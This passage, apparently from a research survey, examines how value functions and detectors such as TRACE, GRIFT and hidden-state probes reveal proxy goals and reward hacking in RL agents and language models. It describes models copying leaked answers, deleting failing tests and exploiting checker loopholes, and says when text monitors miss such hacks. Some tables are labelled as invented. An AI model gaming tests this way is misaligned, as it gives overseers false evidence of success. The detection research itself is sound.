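An accurate critic could also give high values near the end of the level, because fewer hazards remain and the reward is closer. The critic discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent of an immediate one. The evidence that this critic learned a proxy is that removing the coin did not lower the value there, even though there was then no reward to collect.

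The researchers also computed how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output, and the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin. This agrees with the first test but adds little to it, because the sign of such pixel effects is often hard to interpret and the coin had some effect in some images.

### Walking through the wall

The policy's behaviour in the test levels fits two proxies, reaching the wall and moving right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, so the true rate of doing so is at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence.

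In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and was lower once the agent had passed through. A policy that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it instead of continuing to the right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall while the policy had learned to move right.

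Nothing in training required the critic and the policy to agree beyond the wall. In training levels, each step to the right brought the agent closer to the coin, so moving right tended to have a positive advantage. The episode ended at the coin, so no update penalised the policy for continuing past it. The critic learned which places come shortly before a reward, and the policy learned which actions lead there. Both are right on every training level but can disagree on a screen that training never produced.

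The critic was not trained on the area behind the wall, which weakens the test. Its lower value there may be a poor estimate for an unfamiliar image, in which case "valuing the wall" overstates what it learned. But an auditor who inferred the policy's goal from the critic's highest value would be wrong under either explanation.

The disagreement arose even though the policy and the critic shared most of their network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared shared and separate networks on the same family of games. Separating the networks increased the information about the training level in the critic's representation by 35 percent and reduced it in the policy's by 20 percent. In the paper's example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, the policy depends only on whether the current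 part is acceptable, while the value estimate also depends on how many parts are still to come. A retrofitted value model is usually a separate network, so it may rely on features of the level that the policy doesn't use.

The CoinRun result means that even if retrofitting perfectly reconstructed the missing critic, it would not show which goal the policy pursues. A reconstruction of this critic would have suggested that the goal was the wall, but the policy had learned a different proxy.

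### What a retrofit would show in CoinRun

Suppose a researcher froze the CoinRun policy, discarded its critic and fitted a new value model to fresh rollouts. The table gives the exact values that the new model would be trained to predict. **These values were derived by reasoning, not measured in an experiment.** The derivation ignores discounting and assumes that the policy nearly always survives to the end of a level. The coin label is 1 if the policy gets the coin, and the end label is 1 if it reaches the end.

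| Situation | Training levels, either label | Test levels, coin label | Test levels, end label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the level | near 1 | about 0.6 | near 1 |
| Coin directly in the policy's path | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Coin just missed | hardly occurs | near 0 | near 1 |
| At the end wall, coin behind | does not occur | near 0 | 1 |

On the training levels, the two labels agree on practically every rollout, so they lead to the same value model. Its curve would be almost flat, with dips where the policy is in danger. The network could predict success from the coin, the wall or both. Nothing in the data would favour one of these, so the choice might even depend on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of more than 1,000 maze agents, found that retraining with a different random seed could change whether an agent preferred an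 object's colour or its shape. Those agents were policies, but two value models fitted to the same rollouts could differ in the same way.

On test levels scored by the coin, the value would start at about 0.6, the success rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, and fall sharply when the policy ran past the coin. If the policy were pursuing the coin, it would turn back, and the value would stay high. The drop would therefore show that the policy doesn't turn back for the coin, provided that the network can tell that the coin is behind the agent. A network without memory often can't tell this once the coin is off the screen.

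The same model could also mislead an auditor who repeated the test with and without a visible coin. The coin would now have a large effect on the value, because the label depends on it, and the auditor might conclude that the policy pursues the coin. The training critic did not react to the coin, although it described the same policy.

On test levels scored by reaching the end, the value would be close to 1 throughout, and the coin would hardly affect it. This curve would look much like the training critic's. Producing it requires changing the game, because touching the coin normally ends the episode. Without that change, a coin in the policy's path would lower the predicted chance of reaching the end, as if the coin had distracted the agent. The curve also can't distinguish reaching the wall from moving right, since a policy that stops at the wall and one that walks through it both reach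 the end.

Comparing the two labels on test levels would show that the policy reaches the end far more reliably than it gets the coin, but counting outcomes in the rollouts would show the same thing.

### A refitted critic for simulated robots

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues fitted a new value network to a fixed policy and compared it with the critic from training. Their agents were simulated robots learning to walk or hop. The new network learned from 5 million state-action pairs sampled from the fixed policy, whereas each training update used 2,048.

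The training critic's targets were built partly from its own earlier predictions, and it fitted them well even on data it had not seen. But its predictions for unseen states differed by about 50 percent from the rewards the policy went on to earn. The refitted network gave much less noisy policy updates than the training critic when each was used as the baseline.

This supports the expectation that a retrofit can estimate value better than the critic it replaces. It also means that a good retrofit will not reproduce the training critic's output, including its errors. The experiment does not address goals, because the robots had one reward and the researchers did not put that reward in conflict with a proxy.

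### Reading a value function feature by feature

A value network can also show which objects in a scene matter to the agent. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) analysed a different CoinRun agent whose critic estimated the discounted chance of finishing the level. They traced the critic's output back to a middle layer of the network and found groups of neurons there that responded to saws, enemies, coins and other objects.

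This explained some of the critic's errors. In one case the value rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin. In another it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network misclassified the agent itself as a saw.

The first error shows that this critic, unlike that of Langosco and colleagues, responded to something that looked like a coin. The two groups used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. The coin-like shape also appeared next to a wall, where coins always lay in training, so the network may have recognised coins only in their usual surroundings.

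Hilton and colleagues then tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to stop it from detecting particular objects. The first number in each row is the share of 10,000 levels that the original agent failed because of that object.

| Object removed from the network's view | Original agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saws | 0.37% | 12.76% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 4.69% |

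Failures from other causes changed little, except that collisions with right-moving enemies rose after the second edit. Making the saws completely invisible raised failures to 32.20 percent, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

The edits confirm that the policy used features found through the critic. They could do so because both outputs depended on the same layer. If a retrofitted value model is a separate network, editing its features can't affect the policy. A small value head trained on the frozen policy's own activations would let edits affect both. Even then, the edits would show only which hazards the policy detects, and testing whether the coin is its goal would require moving the coin.

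The variety of the training levels matters too. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how long each level takes. A value model fitted to a frozen policy's rollouts from a few levels could do the same.

### Editing the state to question the critic

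In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) froze a PPO critic from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one thing at a time in the game state and checked whether the value moved as the rules of the game would suggest. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe, so a state with both a diamond to collect and the pickaxe should have a higher value than the three states that lack one or both.

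| Expected result | Share of states where the critic agreed |
|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe together are worth most | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe together are worth most | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value at both stages of the game | 89.06% |

Random values would pass the plant test half the time and the other tests about a quarter of the time. The critic had clearly learned more than just that diamonds are good. But the diamond, iron and plant tests used states just before the agent collected the item, so they don't show whether the critic recognises a distant opportunity.

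The inventory result suggests that the critic learned a shortcut. Each achievement earns its reward only once, and the critic used the items the agent carried to estimate how much reward was left. This usually works, but it can outweigh other information. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone.

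The critic also helped explain why the agent ended 69.0 percent of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. The agent receives a reward of -0.1 for losing a health point and 0.1 for regaining it. With a discount of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later gives a net return of about -0.01. Death in lava has no penalty, so once few achievements remain, dying can give a higher return than continuing. The critic's value was negative immediately before 71.84 percent of the deaths in lava. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent collected more diamonds.

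The critic and the policy agreed here because both had adapted to a fault in the reward, and the situation was common in training. The new training run is the stronger evidence. The critic's value is near zero for much of a late episode, so a negative value alone would be a poor warning of an approaching death, and 28 percent of these deaths had no such warning. Naderi and colleagues suggest using their edits to find unsafe shortcuts in a critic before they affect behaviour. But the edits measure the critic's response, and CoinRun shows why an auditor would need to make the same edits to the policy's input and watch its actions.

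### Measuring goals from behaviour

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured goals without a critic. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of the agents in two stages with a different target in each. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

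The choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

A value model fitted to rollouts from the second stage would probably miss those older preferences. Each maze in that stage contained only the new target, so the policy never had to choose between it and the old one.

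## Value curves as a test for reward hacking in language models

Brown and Young could infer a maze agent's preferences from the object it reached first. But a language model that copies an answer leaked into its prompt can write plausible working around it and finish exactly like a model that solved the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call this implicit reward hacking and propose to detect it by measuring how early in its reasoning the policy can earn the reward. Their test, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), produces something close to a value curve for policies that have no critic. They trained the policies with RLOO and repeated the main comparison with GRPO.

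### Cutting the reasoning and forcing an answer

TRACE starts from an answer that the policy has already finished:

1. Cut the reasoning at several percentages of its length.
2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the policy has to answer at once.
3. Average the proxy reward of the forced answers. In mathematics there are five per cut. In code there is one, and its reward is the share of test cases it passes, or 1 if it triggers a planted loophole.
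4. Plot the average against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

This area is the TRACE score. It is close to 1 if the policy could have earned the reward from the start, and low if the reward arrives only near the end. With five answers per point, each point has a standard error of up to 0.22. Averaging over ten cuts would reduce the error of the area to about 0.07.

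The curve differs from a state value in what happens after the cut. State value assumes that the policy carries on reasoning, whereas TRACE stops it:

forced-answer value of s = V(s followed by the end-of-reasoning marker)

The difference matters for the copier and the solver from the earlier example, who both get 90 percent of their training problems right. In the table, each answers one problem correctly, the copier by copying. The numbers are invented.

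| Reasoning kept | Solver, state value | Solver, forced answer | Copier, state value | Copier, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An exact value model would barely separate the two policies, because a competent solver is likely to succeed from the first token. Forcing answers partway through the reasoning separates them clearly. However, the policy seldom stops reasoning at those points by itself, so a value model fitted to its ordinary rollouts would have to extrapolate there. A researcher could instead fit a second model to forced answers and avoid further sampling.

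When an early forced answer succeeds, the answer was available to the policy, but the policy may not have relied on it. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew a similar curve without any reward, by checking whether forced answers matched the model's own final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 grade-school problems, each with and without a hint that stated the answer. In the median case, at least four in five forced answers matched after 3 percent of the reasoning with the hint and after 73 percent without it. This timing separated hinted from unhinted answers with an AUROC of 0.88, which rose to 0.93 on the 40 problems that the model solved both ways. The model didn't need the hint on those 40 problems, and nobody had trained it to hack.

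### Planted loopholes and labels

To test TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole in each of two tasks.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative answer passes |
| Code | The prompt contains the solution and an instruction not to use it | Any program with the keyword "else" passes |

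They classed a model as hacking if it earned more reward than a matching model trained without the loophole. An answer counted as a hack if it earned the proxy reward but failed once the loophole was removed. For reward loopholes, they could simply rescore the same answer with a sound checker. For prompt loopholes, they gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it then failed.

That second label is noisy because the model has to write a new answer. If a policy can honestly solve a problem seven times in ten, a single retry would mislabel three in ten of its honest answers as hacks. A wrong hint can also mislead a policy that would have solved the problem without one.

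TRACE flags an answer if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning. The comparison method was a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was a hack. The table gives results for a policy with 3 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

| Training data | TRACE, F1 | Monitor reading the reasoning, F1 |
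|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in every prompt | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Code, solution in every prompt | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, loophole in a quarter or half of the data | above 0.8 | lower |

The monitor did badly in code because the reasoning looked like an ordinary explanation of the copied program. It also did badly on the negative-answer loophole, where the policy reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE caught this because the forced answers were negative from the earliest cuts.

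The near-perfect score in mathematics is somewhat inflated. The honest group in that test includes correct answers to prompts without a leaked answer, which no policy could answer early by copying, so part of what TRACE detected may have been the leak in the prompt. A harder evaluation would use only prompts with a leak and test whether TRACE can distinguish answers the policy copied from those it worked out.

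In the GRPO runs, the hacking model's score rose sharply as its reward rose, and the honest twin's score fell. This is evidence that the signal doesn't depend on RLOO, though it comes from one 3-billion-parameter model.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used the scores to look for unknown loopholes. They split the answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the leaked problem number. The search was not blind, because their prompt included the information that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The clusters may well have helped, though, since clusters made from the monitor's labels did not lead to the loophole.

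### When the assumptions fail

TRACE depends on the shortcut being easier than the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues varied the shortcut's difficulty by replacing a leaked answer, such as 12, with a sum such as 3×3+3. The policy took longer to learn the longer shortcuts but eventually earned almost full reward with all of them. It also tended to write the calculation down, which made the hack easier for a text monitor to catch. A text monitor may therefore work best on elaborate shortcuts, where the forced-answer curve would rise later.

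A policy may also find the shortcut only partway through its reasoning. EleutherAI, a research group, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on exploits of faulty code checkers and searched the reasoning behind its successful exploits for words such as "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits had no such word. At a later checkpoint most had one, and the first such word appeared a median of 41 percent of the way through the reasoning. If the model decides on the exploit only at that point, answers forced by cutting its reasoning off earlier would mostly be honest attempts.

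Tasks with few possible answers cause the opposite problem. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses earns an average reward of 0.25 without reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles relied less on their reasoning, and they suspect the models were guessing from the candidate answers.

Length can distort the score as well. Suppose an honest policy finds the answer after 300 of 500 tokens, so the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 60 percent and the area is 0.40. If training teaches it to add 500 tokens of checking, the jump comes at 30 percent and the area is 0.70, although the policy still takes 300 tokens to find the answer. Comparing the trained and initial models on problems known to have no loopholes would reveal this inflation.

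The threshold relies on the initial model being honest. If honest answers score 0.40, hacks score 0.95 and the initial model hacks 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.51 and still catches a typical hack. If the initial model hacks 80 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.84 and misses many milder hacks. In the code test with leaked solutions, hacking was already present at the earliest checkpoint that Wang, Joshi and colleagues examined, which may partly explain the lower F1 on that test. The initial model also does not determine when hacking will begin. *SimHack* (2026) found that one initial policy could produce very different hacking trajectories under different training recipes.

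Finally, the test requires the model to write reasoning that can be cut short. With the "else" loophole, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing any, so neither TRACE nor the monitor had reasoning to examine.

### Gradient fingerprints

A later method needs neither forced answers nor a reward. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

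1. Pick the five layers where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next, and attach small trainable matrices to them while the model itself stays frozen.
2. Compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to those matrices.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection. This is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Split the fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert inspect the 16 most central answers in each to decide which cluster is the hacking one. A strong language model played the expert.

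They compared it with TRACE on the leaked mathematics and code tasks and on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions where the policy can guess.

| Task | GRIFT, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Text monitor, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| Code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| Mathematics, early in training | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

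The mathematics row shows that TRACE works much less well before hacking becomes common. GRIFT, by contrast, does poorly after hacking becomes common. At step 20, when about 92 percent of answers were hacks, its F1 fell to 0.16 because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size.

F1 can mislead when one class is very common. In one early sample of logic answers, 226 of 258 were hacks, so a rule that flags every answer would score 0.93 if F1 treats hacks as the class to find. The labels in the code test are also a concern. The expert judged 94 to 100 percent of the inspected answers in the "honest" cluster to be honest, but wrong hints showed that 41 to 45 percent of that cluster were hacks.

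The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on F1. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training before hacking dominated, discarded the answers that a detector flagged, and trained the model further on the rest. In code, the share of problems the model really solved rose from 19.6 to 23.3 percent with GRIFT's selection and fell to 15.4 percent with TRACE's. In mathematics, the share was 37.1 percent with GRIFT and 35.0 percent with TRACE, a difference within sampling error on 440 problems.

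Gradients also did better than activations in mathematics. Clusters of hidden states from the same layers had an F1 of 0.61 to 0.66 in the early steps, and a linear classifier trained on the same states had 0.49. The correctness probes described earlier had more success with hidden states, but they predicted a different label, and here a hack and an honest answer are both correct.

### Right answers reached by the wrong method

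Policies also take shortcuts that nobody planted. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied cases where a model answered a science problem correctly but guessed or searched instead of carrying out the step the problem was meant to test. They call this solution hacking. Their judge is a majority vote of three language models, calibrated on 300 solutions labelled by PhD-level experts.

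The judge flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent at competition level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Among answers marked correct on the two harder levels, it flagged 8.2 to 44.1 percent, depending on the model. When a prompt discouraged shortcuts and allowed the models to give up, reported accuracy on a set of hard problems fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share of answers that were correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent.

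Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge found only 61 percent of expert-confirmed hacks, but it also flagged 17 percent of clean solutions. At those error rates, the judge overcounts hacks whenever they make up less than about 30 percent of solutions. The false-alarm rate must be far lower on easy problems, where the judge flagged almost nothing, so the bias probably varies with difficulty.

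One of their examples also shows that whether a solution counts as a hack depends on the intended reward. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This is a hack under the judge's definition because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. A benchmark designer may want the model to use number theory, but the search is acceptable to someone who only wants the primes.

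If the label is a correct final answer, all these answers are successes for a value model. TRACE would detect only some of them. A guessed answer is available early, but the search for the primes produces an answer only once the search is done, so the curve would rise as late as it would for an honest derivation. Ren and colleagues didn't run TRACE, so this is a prediction.

### Detectors fitted to a policy's outputs

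No published study seems to have fitted a value model to a frozen policy's rollouts and used it to detect reward hacking or a proxy goal, though several come close.

The closest work is *HACKTRACE* by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to TRACE despite the similar name. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing code and running tests. In some problems the model could edit the test file. Another language model labelled 136,900 of the attempts with the help of hidden tests. A fixed rule labelled the other 36,661 as free of shortcuts because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. The detectors are small classifiers on the policy's hidden states. One of them, MultiMax, scores every token with a linear function and averages the eight highest scores.

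Two labels were possible. The attempt label is 1 if the final files contain a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded output. The exploit label also requires the visible tests to pass and the hidden tests to fail. For problems with editable tests, the table gives the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one on the same problem.

| Detector | Label in training | Ranking attempts | Ranking successful exploits |
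|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | Attempt | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| MultiMax | Exploit | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Averaged hidden states | Attempt | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Averaged hidden states | Exploit | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The last column rests on 333 exploits, 80 percent of them on three problems, but the reversal in the bottom row still illustrates a problem with the exploit label. Most shortcuts in this setting failed, and the label counts failed shortcuts as negatives, so a detector trained on it can rank an attempted shortcut below honest work. The exploit label is nearly the same as the label suggested earlier for comparing two rewards, "earned the proxy but not the intended reward". A value model fitted to that label would have the same problem, because it would estimate whether a shortcut will succeed.

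These detectors aren't quite value models, because Jiang and colleagues trained them on finished turns and then applied them to unfinished ones. Their early scores may therefore not match the probability of a later shortcut, though MultiMax still ranked 95 percent of pairs correctly after seeing 75 percent of the last turn. The prompt told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so the model was partly following instructions when it took shortcuts. The study therefore doesn't show that the detectors would recognise a policy that had learned to cheat against instructions.

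The activations also added little information beyond the finished files. A logistic regression on 22 features of the code and tests ranked 98.5 percent of pairs correctly, while MultiMax ranked 98.7 percent correctly and a combination of several detectors 99.7 percent. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a more extreme case, in which the hack was a value copied from the prompt and a near-perfect probe was hardly more useful than a simple text search.

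*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also reads hidden states while the model writes, but its labels record whether a hacking model or a control model produced the text. A classifier trained on these labels can learn any difference between the two models.

EleutherAI estimated something closer to a state value, the chance that a policy exploits a checker after a given opening. It estimated this chance by sampling, then weighted it by the policy's probability of writing the opening. In the first checkpoints, the weighted estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low because most real exploits began with innocent reasoning. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but mainly by distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

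Estimating a new policy's reward from an older policy's records has also failed as a test for reward hacking. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study with one random seed, the records contained almost nothing relevant to any of the hacking policies or to the best honest policy. None of the six diagnostics could distinguish hacking from a harmless change of similar size.

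### A design for a fitted detector

A direct test would fit one network to a frozen policy and compare its estimates for the proxy and the intended reward:

1. Train a policy with GRPO on coding tasks that contain a loophole, and a twin on the same tasks without it. Freeze both, and keep the initial model.
2. Sample rollouts from each and record whether the visible and the hidden tests pass. This gives four outcomes: both, only the visible tests, only the hidden tests, or neither. Record separately whether the policy attempted a shortcut.
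3. Fit a network for each policy that predicts from every prefix the probabilities of the four outcomes and of an attempt. Average the loss so that every prefix counts equally.
4. On new problems, find the largest jumps in each curve and sample at least 100 continuations from either side of them.
5. Repeat the test on a kind of loophole that the fitting data did not contain.

The table shows what the estimates might look like for one coding session, with two alternative endings. The numbers are invented.

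| Point in the session | Visible tests pass | Hidden tests pass | Only visible tests pass | Shortcut attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy has read the task | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| First program fails two tests | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Ending A: it deletes both failing tests | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Ending B: it deletes one, and the other still fails | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

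In ending A, the two success estimates diverge sharply. In ending B, both are low, so only the attempt estimate distinguishes it from an honest failure.

The attempt label should come from the environment where possible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds games with known exploits and a check that records the exact step at which an agent triggers one. Language models are much less reliable as judges of a transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), one judged 40 agent sessions without records from the test system and was right 36 percent of the time. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 found 45 percent of the hacks when it saw each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several.

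Rare outcomes will limit how well the value model fits. Before reinforcement learning, successful exploits made up 0.5 percent of the training sessions with editable tests that Jiang and colleagues collected. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 190,000 rollouts. After plain GRPO, 82 to 91 percent of the passing solutions were cheats, and honest passes became rare, at 5 to 8 percent of attempts. Having the frozen policy complete rollouts that other checkpoints started would supply more examples of both exploits and honest passes.

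The network also has to beat simpler methods, such as counting outcomes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model through GRPO training by counting outcomes. The proxy reward climbed while the true reward stayed near zero, and accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The comparison should also include three other methods: TRACE, a classifier of the finished files, and a network that is given only the prompt and can therefore learn only which problems tend to lead to cheating.

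The hardest part of the test is the loophole left out of the fitting data. If the attempt estimate rises only for exploits included in that data, the network has learned only to recognize known exploits, which the environment's own checks would find without it.
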